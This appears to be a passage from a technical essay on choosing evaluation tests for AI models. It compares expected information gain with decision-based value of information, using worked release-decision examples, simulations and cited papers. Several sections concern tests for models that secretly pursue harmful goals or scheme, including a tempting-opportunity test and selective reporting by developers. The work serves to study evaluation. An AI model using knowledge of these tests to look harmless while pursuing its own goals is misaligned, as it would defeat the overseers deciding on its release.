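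A release committee has a different job from Bernardo's evaluator. It gains nothing from giving an accurate probability for a harmless quirk, and it loses a great deal by releasing a harmful model. In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot provided a way to treat both cases together. He allowed any concave function of the probabilities (one that never bends upward) to serve as a measure of uncertainty. One way to construct such a function is to start from a decision and take the expected loss of the best available action under current beliefs. The result is the generalized entropy:

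$$H_L(p)=\min_a\sum_g p(g)\,L(a,g)$$

Here *L* is the utility lost by taking action *a* instead of the best action for hypothesis *g*. The VOI of a test is the average fall in this quantity, just as EIG is the average fall in Shannon entropy.

In the release example, releasing a harmful model loses 100 and withholding a harmless one loses 10. At a probability of harm *p*, the generalized entropy is therefore the smaller of 100*p* and 10(1 − *p*). It rises linearly to a peak at the action threshold of 9.1 percent, then falls linearly. At the 5 percent prior it equals 5.0, which is the value of perfect information. It becomes 3.2 if the model takes the tempting opportunity and 3.1 if it declines. The weighted average is 3.095, and the reduction of 1.905 from 5.0 is the VOI calculated earlier.

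In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot gives three standard members of the family. They come from reporting probabilities under the logarithmic score, naming the most likely hypothesis, and estimating a quantity under squared error. The table applies these three, and the release decision, to the three tests. The units differ from row to row, so values can be compared only within a row.

| What the decision maker does | Payment | Quirk probe | Tempting opportunity | Noisy audit |
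|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a probability for each hypothesis | Logarithm of the probability given to the true one | 0.708 | 0.067 | 0.0019 |
| Names the most likely hypothesis | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.403 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Reports the probability of harm | Minus the squared error | 0.0017 | 0.0120 | 0.0001 |
| Releases or withholds | Utilities in the example | 0 | 1.905 | 0 |

The tempting opportunity ranks above the audit in every row, as Blackwell's theorem requires. DeGroot proved the converse in 1962. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one experiment is above another in Blackwell's order exactly when it leaves no more expected uncertainty under every concave uncertainty function. The quirk probe and the tempting opportunity change order between rows, so ranking them requires choosing an uncertainty function.

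Evaluators can't avoid choosing a utility function by picking a measure that looks neutral. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that every concave function of beliefs that equals zero at certainty measures the expected utility lost to uncertainty in some decision problem. DeGroot likewise argues that the distinction between measures with and without a utility function is less sharp than it first appears. An evaluator who ranks tests by expected information gain (EIG) is using the utilities of someone rewarded for describing the model accurately.

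### Separating the information that bears on release

EIG has a property called the chain rule, which makes it possible to see how much of a test's score concerns the release decision. Let *C* be the class of the goal hypothesis, harmful or harmless. Then

$$I(G;Y)=I(C;Y)+I(G;Y\mid C)$$

where *I*(*G*;*Y*) is another way to write the EIG of a test with outcome *Y*. The first term on the right is the targeted information gain from the worked example. The other term is the information that the test provides about the goal once the class is known.

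About 96 percent of the quirk probe's EIG, 0.677 bits, concerns which kind of harmless model the company has. Targeted gain leaves that part out and counts only the remaining 0.031 bits, so an evaluator can't raise it by splitting a hypothesis into varieties that the company would treat alike.

The quirk probe can still have some targeted gain and no value because the two uncertainty functions have different shapes. Entropy is curved everywhere, so any movement in the probability of harm reduces it on average. The tent-shaped function has straight sides, so movement along one side has no effect on average. Whitmeyer (2024) points out in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that this happens in any decision with finitely many actions worth considering, because each action is best over a whole region of beliefs.

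Changing the target doesn't help, because the most precise target available is the identity of the best action, which in this example is the same as whether the model is harmful. *Revelation Control* (2026) states that extra information has value exactly when no policy based on the coarser information remains optimal once the finer information is available. "Always release" remains optimal after either result of the quirk probe, so the probe has no value. With a repair option, that policy is no longer optimal, which is why the same probe gained value in the example.

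Targeted gain can also rank tests wrongly. With a 10 percent prior probability of harm, VOI ranks the quirk probe first, but the probe's targeted gain is only 0.060 bits, against 0.112 for the tempting opportunity. Much of the tempting opportunity's information comes from flags that only confirm the company's default decision to withhold. Ordinary EIG matches VOI here only because it counts information about the quirk.

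### How much a few bits can be worth

Targeted gain does limit VOI from above. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, who studies how algorithms should choose their next computation, proves a bound that applies equally to tests:

$$\mathrm{VOI}\le R\sqrt{\frac{I}{2}}$$

*R* is the range of utilities, and *I* is the information gain in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the utilities depend only on whether the model is harmful, *I* can be the targeted gain, which tightens the bound.

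The proof starts from a single result *y*. Let *V*(*p*) be the expected utility of the best action under beliefs *p*, and let *a* be the best action after the result, when beliefs have moved from *p* to *p<sub>y</sub>*. Before the test, action *a* was available and may not have been the best, so *V*(*p*) is at least its expected utility at that time. Therefore

$$V(p_y)-V(p)\le\sum_g\bigl(p_y(g)-p(g)\bigr)U(a,g)\le R\,d(p_y,p)$$

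where *d* is the total probability that the result moves from some hypotheses to others. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that *d* is at most the square root of half the divergence between the new and old beliefs. Divergence is a measure of how far beliefs have moved, and its average over all results is the EIG. The last step is to average over results. By Jensen's inequality the average of several square roots is at most the square root of their average, and this gives the bound.

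For the tempting opportunity, utilities run from −100 to 10, so *R* is 110. The test's 0.067 bits are 0.046 nats. The square root of half of that is 0.152, and multiplying by *R* gives a bound of 16.7. The actual VOI is 1.905, and the value of perfect information already caps VOI at 5.0, so the bound adds nothing here. The averaging step loosens the bound most, because this test usually moves 2 percent of the probability and occasionally moves 63 percent.

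The bound is more useful for screening out very weak tests. With the same utilities, a test that uses up 1 unit of utility isn't worth running unless it provides at least 0.00024 bits of information about harm. A developer with hundreds of candidate tests could discard those below that figure without working out what it would do after each result.

A tighter limit can be calculated. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) reports that the information theorist Ruslan Stratonovich defined the value of an amount of information as the highest expected utility achievable with it. In the release example, a test that gives 0.067 bits about harm can be worth at most about 2.5. The tempting-opportunity test is worth three-quarters of that. The grading-check test, worth 2.55, is almost exactly at the limit for its 0.068 bits.

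These limits rise with the stakes, while EIG stays the same. Suppose the harmful goal were 50 times less likely, with a prior of 0.1 percent, and releasing a model with that goal were 50 times worse, with a utility of −5,000. The tempting opportunity's EIG would fall to 0.0017 bits, about a fortieth of its former value, but its VOI would still be 1.90. A rare hypothesis contributes little entropy, but its contribution to expected loss also depends on the size of the loss. An evaluator ranking tests by EIG would therefore almost never choose a test for a rare catastrophe if any common quirk remained to investigate.

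Tuisov also constructs problems in which the most informative computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. For a given range of utilities, the inequality implies that a computation with very little information has little value, but it implies nothing about the value of a computation with a lot of information.

### The value of weak evidence

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. Free information can't have negative value, so if larger amounts are useful, the returns to information must increase over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and examines its assumptions.

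The original version has finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, and a parameter that sets the strength of the test, with zero meaning no information. The outcome probabilities must change smoothly as the parameter rises from zero. As it falls back to zero, the best action after each result must approach the same action. Under these conditions, a slight increase in strength from zero changes the best action only slightly or not at all, and a slight change to an action that was already best brings almost no gain.

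*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) analyzes a person's choice of how much insurance to buy. If the risk is so low that the person buys none, a small piece of information has exactly zero value. If the person already has some cover, the information leads to a small adjustment, and its value is proportional to the square of that adjustment, so halving the strength of the evidence would cut its value to about a quarter.

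The release decision resembles the case of the person without insurance. Suppose the noisy audit flags 20 percent of harmless models, and better investigators can raise the share of harmful models it flags. With the 5 percent prior, the audit has no value until that share reaches 38 percent, and each further percentage point adds 0.05 to its value. A company that paid to raise the share from 30 to 35 percent would gain nothing from a single audit.

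EIG must also start slowly, because it is itself the value of a decision. Raising the harmful flag rate from 20 to 25 percent yields 0.0005 bits, and raising it from 20 to 30 percent yields 0.0019, nearly four times as much. But EIG is above zero as soon as the two flag rates differ, so it can still rank two weak tests when VOI is zero for both.

Chade and Schlee show that the result fails if the decision maker starts out indifferent between actions. If the prior probability of harm were exactly at the action threshold, any evidence would favor one action, and the ordinary 30 percent audit would be worth 0.91. The result also fails for a test that rarely produces an informative result but is conclusive when it does. Suppose a harmless model never takes some tempting opportunity and a harmful one takes it 1 percent of the time. That test is already worth 0.05, because a single flag would prove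 the model harmful.

Chade and Schlee argue that no relabeling of the scale used to measure information removes the slow start in its value if the first unit of information has a real cost. Whitmeyer instead measures information by an average divergence, such as the fall in entropy, and lets the decision maker choose the best test for each amount. The value of information then has diminishing returns from the start, and the first small amount has a positive marginal value. If an adversary chooses the test, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

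Both results can hold because a test can provide the same number of bits by giving weak evidence every time or conclusive evidence occasionally. For a developer that would release by default, Whitmeyer's result favors looking for tests that could occasionally show conclusively that a model is harmful. The Radner–Stiglitz result applies when only weak evidence is available, in which case the developer must either gather enough to cross the threshold or gather none.

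### Looking more than one test ahead

Information gain is additive over a sequence of tests, so the EIG of two tests together is the EIG of the first plus the average EIG of the second once the first result is known. In his 1956 paper, Lindley treated additivity as a distinguishing feature of Shannon's measure, but DeGroot showed that the property holds for every measure in the family, including VOI.

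If test outcomes are independent given the goal hypothesis, running one test first can raise another test's VOI but can't, on average, raise its EIG. A test's EIG is the uncertainty about its outcome minus the uncertainty that would remain if the goal were known. Earlier results may make the outcome easier to predict, but they don't change how predictable it would be to someone who knew the goal. In the example, running the quirk probe first lowers the audit's EIG from 0.00192 to 0.00185 bits but raises its VOI from 0 to 0.43.

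This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, makes a one-step rule fairly safe for EIG. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) cites a classic theorem about scores that have diminishing returns and never fall when a test joins the batch. For such scores, repeatedly adding the test with the largest immediate gain produces a batch with at least 63 percent of the best possible score for its size. A batch chosen this way for EIG therefore provides at least 63 percent of the information that the best batch of its size would, but it may provide a much smaller share of the best possible decision value.

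VOI has no such guarantee. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that VOI can lack diminishing returns even when all outcomes are independent given the hypothesis, because it may take several observations to change an action. A one-step VOI rule can then stop too early, as it would if the quirk probe and the audit were the only tests available.

An evaluator who looked two tests ahead would run the audit first and the quirk probe only after a flag. If each test cost 0.1, the expected gain after costs would be 0.31. The evaluator plans this way by working backward from the end, comparing, for each possible set of results, deciding at once with running another test and continuing in the best way from there. Tuisov proves that stopping is right exactly when no available test has positive net value under this calculation. The early stop therefore results from the one-step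 shortcut and doesn't count against VOI.

Planning several tests ahead can require a lot of computation. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, note that an exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of observations, so practitioners usually assume that only one more test will follow. The paper proposes an approximation based on the statistical behavior of large samples. When the structure of the problem permits an exact plan, using one can reduce errors. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* reports an experiment in which an expert was asked about individual DNA positions to locate the boundaries of certain regions. With six questions, an optimal plan had a classification error 25 percent lower than choosing the questions one at a time.

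One-step EIG can also fail when one test is needed to set up another. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) studied simulated environments whose responses depend on earlier actions. A designer has several candidate models of an environment and must choose a series of actions to distinguish them. In all four environments, the EIG of every first action was exactly zero because the candidate models predicted the same immediate response. Their predictions began to differ only after two to four steps.

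The one-step rule chose arbitrarily among these zero-scoring actions and succeeded in two of the four environments. The third required pulling two different levers in the right order, and the rule never found that sequence. In the fourth, it succeeded or failed depending on the order in which the program listed the actions. Searching over whole sequences of the necessary length succeeded in all four.

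Diminishing returns did not help because each action changed what the next could reveal. A multi-turn behavioral test can have the same structure. Every hypothesis about a model's goals might predict the same behavior when the model first gets access to a simulated company's files, and different behavior only once it finds something there worth exploiting. An evaluator who scored the test one turn at a time would see no reason to grant the access.

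Murjani and Patel also provide a fast algorithm that finds how many steps ahead a designer must look to separate two candidate models, although the search for the sequence of actions still grows exponentially with that number. Planning made no difference to the final evidence in their four small environments, where random actions found the right sequence often enough. It mattered much more in a longer series of simulated corridors with the informative action at the far end. At a depth of eight steps and with five attempts, the planned experiment favored one model over the other by about 1,000 to 1, while random actions gave barely better than even odds.

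## Arguments about results that serve unknown or several decisions

Every VOI figure so far depends on knowing who will decide, what the options are and how bad each mistake would be. The person choosing the tests may know none of this, and the company may not have agreed on how bad a harmful release would be. Other people will also use the results, such as a regulator, a customer deciding whether to give the model access to its files, or the team that trains the next model. A test chosen for one decision may be useless for theirs. The best argument for EIG is that it gives a test some credit for every decision the result might serve. When the question is whether a model is harmful, this argument can be stated exactly.

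### Information gain as a sum over thresholds

Take a release decision with action threshold *c*. Only the ratio of the two possible losses affects the threshold, so we can rescale them to add up to 1. Releasing a harmful model then loses 1 − *c*, and withholding a harmless one loses *c*. If the probability of harm is *p*, the best action has an expected loss of

$$H_c(p)=\min\{\,p(1-c),\;(1-p)\,c\,\}$$

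This is the tent-shaped generalized entropy from the previous section, on a new scale. Now give each threshold a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) and add up the losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A decision-maker with a threshold below *p* withholds the model, and one with a threshold above *p* releases it, so the sum has two parts:

$$\int_0^1\frac{H_c(p)}{c(1-c)}\,dc=(1-p)\int_0^p\frac{dc}{1-c}+p\int_p^1\frac{dc}{c}=-(1-p)\ln(1-p)-p\ln p$$

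The result is Shannon's entropy in nats. A test's VOI at threshold *c* is the average fall in *H<sub>c</sub>*, and its targeted information gain is the average fall in entropy. Dividing by ln 2 to convert nats to bits gives

$$\text{targeted gain about harm}=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\int_0^1\frac{\mathrm{VOI}_c}{c(1-c)}\,dc$$

With two hypotheses, EIG is a weighted sum of VOI over every possible threshold. The weights have no finite total, so the sum is not a true average, but it stays finite because a test's value approaches zero at the extreme thresholds.

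M. J. Schervish proved the general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Under mild conditions, every payment rule that rewards honest probabilities is a weighted sum of losses from two-way decisions with different probability thresholds, and the weights depend on the rule. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to 1966 and gives the weight at each threshold as how sharply the rule's entropy curves there. Squared error weights every threshold equally, while the logarithm gives a threshold of 1 percent about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50 percent.

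*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) checked the logarithmic case by simulation. A system combines two reports about whether an answer is faulty, then either releases the answer or pays for human review. For each formula used to combine the reports, the simulation measured the shortfall from the true probability, first by logarithmic score and then by adding up the extra decision costs over all thresholds. The two figures agreed to four decimal places. Testing at a single threshold can hide differences between formulas. Four formulas made identical decisions at a threshold of 50 percent, but at 20 percent a poorly matched one cost 0.182 per round, against an achievable minimum of 0.165.

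Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) interprets the weight on a threshold as the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. For example, someone wondering about rain may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet, without yet knowing which. An evaluator who has no idea which decisions will follow can therefore still value a test by spreading the weight over a wide range of thresholds.

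### What a stricter decision-maker would pay for

In the worked example, the quirk probe left the probability of harm at either 0.5 or 8.7 percent, both below the developer's threshold of 9.1 percent. The probe can change the decision of anyone whose threshold lies between 0.5 and 8.7 percent. The next table keeps the 5 percent prior and the benefit of 10 from releasing a harmless model, and varies the loss from releasing a harmful one.

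| Loss from releasing a harmful model | Action threshold | Best action now | VOI of quirk probe | VOI of tempting opportunity | VOI of noisy audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 1% | Withhold | 2.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 490 | 2% | Withhold | 3.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 190 | 5% | Either | 4.05 | 3.71 | 0.95 |
| 140 | 6.7% | Release | 1.68 | 2.71 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 9.1% | Release | 0 | 1.91 | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | Release | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

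A decision-maker with a threshold of 2 percent would withhold the model by default. Seeing the quirk would justify release, but seeing the model decline the tempting opportunity would not, because the probability of harm would still be 3.1 percent. This decision-maker should choose the quirk probe, and the developer should choose the tempting opportunity. The probe is worth more at thresholds between 0.5 and 5.3 percent, and the tempting opportunity is worth more between 5.3 and 68 percent.

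The quirk probe's targeted gain of 0.031 bits is the sum of its value to all these decision-makers. About 70 percent of that sum comes from those with thresholds below 5 percent, who would withhold the model by default. The probe's other 0.677 bits are its value to someone who already knows that the model is harmless, summed over every decision that depends on whether the model has the quirk, such as whether to repair it.

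Logarithmic weighting favors low thresholds almost entirely because the stakes are higher there. When the benefit of release stays at 10, a lower threshold means a larger loss. In the units of the table, a threshold of 20 percent gets only about a quarter more weight than a threshold of 1 percent. Targeted gain would therefore suit an evaluator who thought all low thresholds were about equally likely.

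### Developers who know roughly where they stand

Few developers are that uncertain about their own decision. One with a written release standard already knows roughly how much risk it will accept. If its threshold is somewhere between 7 and 20 percent, a test's value at a threshold of 2 or 50 percent doesn't matter to the release. About a third of the tempting opportunity's targeted gain comes from thresholds above 20 percent, where a company would release a model that had a one-in-five chance of a harmful goal. An evaluator who ranks tests by EIG therefore spends part of the budget on informing decisions that no developer has to make.

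Levinstein makes a similar point about house insurance. How much insurance is worth buying depends on whether the chance of fire is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, so the logarithm fits fairly well there. But it also rewards learning whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million, which wouldn't change anything a homeowner does. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts a related complaint about the area under the ROC curve, a popular score for medical classifiers. For a well-calibrated classifier, that score amounts to averaging over a distribution of cost ratios that makes little clinical sense.

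When the decision is known, choosing tests by expected information gain (EIG) can be very wasteful. Tuisov constructs a case with two unknown facts. The first is a fair coin toss, and the second is true with a small probability, say 5 percent. A mistake about the first is a thousandth as bad as a mistake about the second. Learning the coin toss gives 1 bit and learning the other fact gives 0.29 bits, so EIG ranks the coin toss first, although learning it is worth only 1 percent as much to the decision.

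Someone with no particular decision in mind can also use measures other than EIG. Levinstein compares two ways of investigating a question with even odds. One always moves the probability to 25 or 75 percent. The other has a 20 percent chance of revealing the answer and otherwise reveals nothing. The first scores higher under squared error. The second scores higher under the logarithm, which EIG uses, because the logarithm gives more weight to people with extreme thresholds, and certainty is most useful to them.

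General principles of rationality also don't settle whether to choose tests by information gain or by decision value. In *Modeling the Modeler*, Payró and Piermont (2024) consider an analyst who offers a person choices to learn that person's preferences, a problem close to that of evaluating a model. They propose that identifying preferences more precisely is better, that only what an experiment can reveal should affect its value, and that the value of a finding shouldn't depend on what the experiment would have revealed about someone with different preferences. An analyst who follows these three principles will maximize the expected value of what the experiment identifies, but may value each finding in any way that never makes extra information harmful. The analyst could value findings by how much they reduce entropy or by how much they improve a decision, such as whether to promote an employee.

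Still, a written standard may leave a wide range of thresholds open. A company that promises "low" risk could mean 2 percent or 9 percent, and in the example the tests rank in opposite orders under those two thresholds. The developer is then still uncertain, but only among a few thresholds.

### Averaging over a short list

An evaluator who doesn't know which decisions a test result will serve can list the plausible ones, give each a probability, and average the value of information (VOI) across them. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for medical risk predictions by replacing squared error's equal weighting of all decision thresholds with weights concentrated on the thresholds clinicians might use.

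Suppose the threshold will be either 2 or 9.1 percent, and the company will settle which before it acts. The quirk probe is worth 3.30 if the threshold is 2 percent, and the tempting opportunity is worth 1.91 if it is 9.1 percent. Each is worth nothing at the other threshold. The quirk probe should come first if the 2 percent threshold has more than about a 37 percent chance of applying. At even odds, the quirk probe is worth 1.65, the tempting opportunity 0.95, and the two together 2.82. This calculation needs one more probability than an ordinary VOI calculation, but far less guesswork than weighting every threshold from 0 to 1.

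The evaluator may instead be sure of the threshold but unsure of the prior. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* recommends fixing the cost ratio and averaging over how common the condition might be. For a model release, that would mean fixing the threshold at 9.1 percent and averaging VOI over priors from, say, 1 to 10 percent.

Several decisions on the list may all have to be made, in which case a test's total value is the sum of its values for each. The same test might inform the release, the repair of a quirk and the training plan for the next model. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added together. Leaving out a separate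 use of the results can therefore make an evaluator undervalue a test but not overvalue it.

Adding an option to an existing decision has no such guarantee. Suppose the company in the worked example could also make a restricted release worth 9 whatever the model's goal. It would choose the restricted release by default, and no result of the tempting opportunity would change that choice, so the test's VOI would fall from 1.91 to zero. The quirk probe's VOI would rise from zero to 0.18, because a flag would make the company confident enough in the model's safety to choose full release.

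Adding up values across departments raises a further problem when the organization is averse to risk, because two measures of information's value can rank the departments differently. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* (2025) compares the increase in expected utility that information brings with its buying price, the most that a department should pay for it. One department can take a fair gamble on $1,000 or do nothing. Another can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of winning $2,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $2,000. Both have the same risk-averse utility function. Over a range of moderate risk aversion, information brings a larger increase in expected utility to the first department but has a higher buying price for the second.

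Expected utility gains and buying prices are certain to agree across decisions only if utility is linear in money. The paper therefore advises departments not to report expected utility gains to headquarters when risk attitude matters. It shows that buying prices can be safely compared under an exponential utility function if the departments' payoffs are independent. The payoffs of decisions about one AI model usually aren't independent, because a harmful goal in the model would affect all of them. A risk-averse developer would therefore do better to analyze the decisions together.

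### Results that someone else will act on

Averaging VOI over several decision-makers assumes that each will make the best use of the result. A regulator may instead follow a fixed procedure, or start from beliefs that the developer considers wrong. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study an experimenter who chooses what data to collect while somebody else uses the data to choose an action. They score each design by its "usage risk", the experimenter's own expected loss when the other party's rule determines the action. If several rules might apply, the experimenter minimizes either the average or the worst-case usage risk.

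In one simulation, a manufacturer inspects a lot of goods before a consumer decides whether to accept it. The lot has 16 zones, and the manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections, each of which destroys the units it tests. The consumer thinks good lots are rarer than the manufacturer does, suspects four particular zones, and accepts only if at least 80 percent sure that the lot is good. Iqbal and Rainforth trained one inspection policy to anticipate the consumer's rule and compared it with others:

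| Inspection policy | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| Anticipates the consumer's rule | 0.265 |
| Serves the manufacturer's own decision, full budget | 0.414 |
| Maximizes information gain, full budget | 0.432 |
| Inspects at random, full budget | 0.524 |
| Serves the manufacturer's own decision, may stop early | 0.648 |

The policy designed to anticipate the consumer's decision assigned 96 percent of its first five inspections to the suspected zones, compared with 15 percent for the policy designed for the manufacturer's own decision. When the second policy could stop early, it usually stopped once the manufacturer had enough evidence, and the consumer then accepted fewer than 1 percent of lots. An evaluator who was privately convinced that a model was harmless could make the same mistake by stopping long before a skeptical regulator had reason to agree. In this example, EIG did better than VOI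 with early stopping but slightly worse than VOI with the same full budget. Both EIG and VOI did much worse than a policy designed for the person who would decide.

A second simulation modeled a drug trial in which the regulator applies a fixed statistical test. If the company assumed that the regulator shared its beliefs and aims, the best single-stage design was to run no trial, which earned nothing under the real test. An adaptive trial designed for the real test earned about €58 million, roughly 10 percent more than the best single-stage trial. In a third simulation, the experimenter shared 24 measurements between two decision-makers with different rules. A design that gave both equal weight had a lower average loss than a design for either one alone, and its advantage was greatest when the two decision-makers were choosing among mostly different candidates.

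Free information can also do harm when someone else applies the decision rule. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that a test flags. In the worked example, running the noisy audit under that rule would save 100 × 0.015 by stopping harmful models and forgo 10 × 0.19 by stopping harmless ones, for a net value of −0.4. The quirk probe would be worth −4.3. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, for rules based on the posterior, better information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a measure of uncertainty in DeGroot's sense. No version of EIG or ordinary VOI can rank tests correctly under rules that fail this condition, because neither ever gives a test a negative score.

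The method requires the rule to be specified precisely enough for a computer to run it on simulated data. This is a serious limit for model releases, since few regulators have a procedure that precise. A design made for one rule can also do badly under another, and planning for the worst case protects only against the rules the experimenter has listed. The advice to find out what evidence the other party would accept before choosing the tests still applies without a simulation.

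### Different priors and "value per bit"

People who see a test result may also start from different beliefs. In a 2025 online discussion of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, one commenter argued that current tests provide little information about whether future models will scheme. The commenter still considered the tests worthwhile because the "value per bit" was very high. The same result could also be more informative to policymakers than to safety researchers, because policymakers think there is a substantial probability that AI systems never scheme.

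For example, suppose that if AI systems are capable of scheming, a test of a current model has a 60 percent chance of showing it, and if they aren't, no test ever will. Policymakers think there is a 50 percent chance that AI systems are incapable of scheming, and researchers think the chance is 5 percent. The test's EIG is 0.40 bits for the policymakers and 0.06 bits for the researchers. The most informative test therefore depends on whom the evaluator wants to inform.

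Whether a test is worth running depends on its total value compared with its cost, so value per bit is a poor guide by itself. In the earlier example of a rarer but proportionally worse catastrophe, the value per bit of the tempting-opportunity test rose about fortyfold, but the test was no more worth running than before. Still, the commenter's argument shows why a low information score is a weak reason to drop a test for scheming.

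Another participant asked whether it would be dishonest to publish such results to raise awareness if they provided no evidence about future AI, and predicted that doing so would backfire. Whether it is dishonest depends on why the two groups learn different amounts from the results. If policymakers differ only in their prior, an honest report can properly change their beliefs more. But if they also overestimate how closely future models will resemble current ones, they have the likelihoods wrong, and a publisher who knows this and doesn't correct it is exploiting their mistake.

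### When the developer would release anyway

Suppose most of the damage from a harmful model would fall on other people, and the developer counts it as a loss of only 2. Its threshold is then 83 percent. Even if the model took the tempting opportunity, the probability of harm would be 68 percent and the developer would release it. A regulator who counts the loss as 100 would block it. Three calculations for this one test give different answers:

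| Who decides | Whose utilities count | Value of the tempting opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer's | 0 |
| Regulator | Developer's | −0.055 |
| Regulator | Regulator's | 1.905 |

If the regulator can block the release, the first row describes a decision that the developer doesn't control, so it's the wrong basis for choosing tests. The second row is the usage risk calculation from the developer's side, and by that calculation, the developer shouldn't run the test. The mathematics doesn't prevent a developer from using that method to avoid evidence that would stop a release. The third row is the best basis for choosing tests because it includes the harm to everyone else, which is the reason for having a regulator. But a developer has no incentive to use it unless the regulator chooses the tests or requires them.

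Letting a developer choose the tests is less dangerous than letting it hide results. Iqbal and Rainforth show that a decision-maker who sees all the data, interprets it correctly and then takes the best action can't expect to be worse off than with no data, even if someone with opposing interests chose the experiments. The guarantee fails if the experimenter reports only part of the data. A developer could repeat the tempting opportunity until the model declined, then report only that run. The regulator would calculate a 3.1 percent probability of harm, but the correct figure would still be 5 percent, because nearly any model declines eventually and the report would therefore carry no information. A regulator with a threshold of 4 percent would approve a model that it should have blocked.

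If nobody outside the company can block the release, the test has no value for that decision, however informative it is. It could still be worth running for a customer who would refuse to use the model after a bad result, or for legislators deciding whether to give a regulator the power to block the next release. The evaluator would need to estimate how likely those people are to see the result and act on it.

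## Simulation studies that compare the two criteria

The examples and theorems so far show that expected information gain (EIG) and value of information (VOI) can rank tests differently, but not how much a decision-maker would lose by using the wrong one in a realistic problem. Simulations can measure that loss. A computer draws a hidden truth, such as the position of a sound source, and chooses experiments using each criterion. It then makes a decision from the results and scores it against the truth. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times, which they can't do with a real model release. The simulations below concern sensors, pendulums, patients and epidemics, where researchers can specify how the evidence arises.

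### Why the decision score is hard to compute

Working with losses instead of utilities, the best experiment *ξ* is the one with the lowest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\mid\xi}\Bigl[\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid y,\xi}\,\ell(a,\theta)\Bigr]$$

where *θ* is the hidden truth, *y* is the outcome of the experiment and *ℓ* is the loss from taking action *a*. To evaluate this, the computer simulates one outcome and works out the posterior. It then searches for the action with the lowest average loss under that posterior. The best action may differ for the next simulated outcome, so the computer has to search again each time before it can average the results. Then it starts over with the next candidate experiment.

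For a release decision, each search for the best action only compares two numbers. But if the action is a drug dose or a schedule of quarantine rates, each search is a separate optimization problem, and 100 candidate experiments with 1,000 simulated outcomes each would require solving 100,000 of them. Moving the search outside the average over outcomes would be much quicker, but the decision-maker would then have to take the same action after every outcome, which would make the experiment worthless. Computing EIG also requires a posterior for each outcome, but no search, because the best "action" is to report the posterior itself.

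DeGroot and Lindley described decision scores decades ago, but the scores remained impractical for most problems. In *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022) derived such scores for finding the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, using shortcuts that work for one family of statistical models. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on simulated experiments to propose queries quickly. In one task, the network chose which past patients' outcomes to look up before picking one of four treatments for a new patient. Across 100 test patients, it picked the right treatment significantly more often than five other methods, including one that maximized information about which treatment was best. That method took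 572 seconds to choose each query, while the network took 0.015 seconds after about 10 hours of training on a graphics processor.

### Losses with a known best action

Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, avoid searching for the best action by using losses for which a formula gives it. For example, when a predicted number is scored by its squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean and its expected loss is the posterior variance, which can be calculated directly.

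The same shortcut works for a whole family of losses, called Bregman divergences, for which the best action is always an average under the posterior. The logarithmic loss, which leads to EIG, belongs to this family. The losses can also carry weights, for cases in which errors about some truths matter more than errors about others. For a weighted squared error,

$$\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(z)\,(z-a)^2\bigr]=\bar w\,\mathrm{Var}_w(z)$$

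Here *w̄* is the average weight, and Var<sub>w</sub> is the variance after multiplying the probability of each value *z* by its weight and rescaling. The choice between releasing and withholding a model falls outside the family because the two actions cannot be averaged, but the shortcut is unnecessary when there are only two actions.

In their first experiment, the computer had to learn a curve. It started with three known points, chose 25 more, and then predicted the curve at 97 positions. One score aimed to reduce ordinary squared error. The other aimed to reduce a weighted version in which errors cost more where the curve is high. The figures are averages over 25 runs:

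| How the computer chose points | Ordinary squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce ordinary error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Choosing points to reduce the weighted error made that error a third lower than choosing them to reduce the ordinary error. But it also made the ordinary error more than four times as large, which was worse than choosing points at random. Both scores are decision scores, so this experiment measures how much worse the results get from targeting the wrong decision, not from using EIG. The pattern held on three real datasets, about concrete, yacht hulls and property prices, where each score did best on its own loss. When the loss on property prices penalized overestimates much more than underestimates, the gap was often tenfold.

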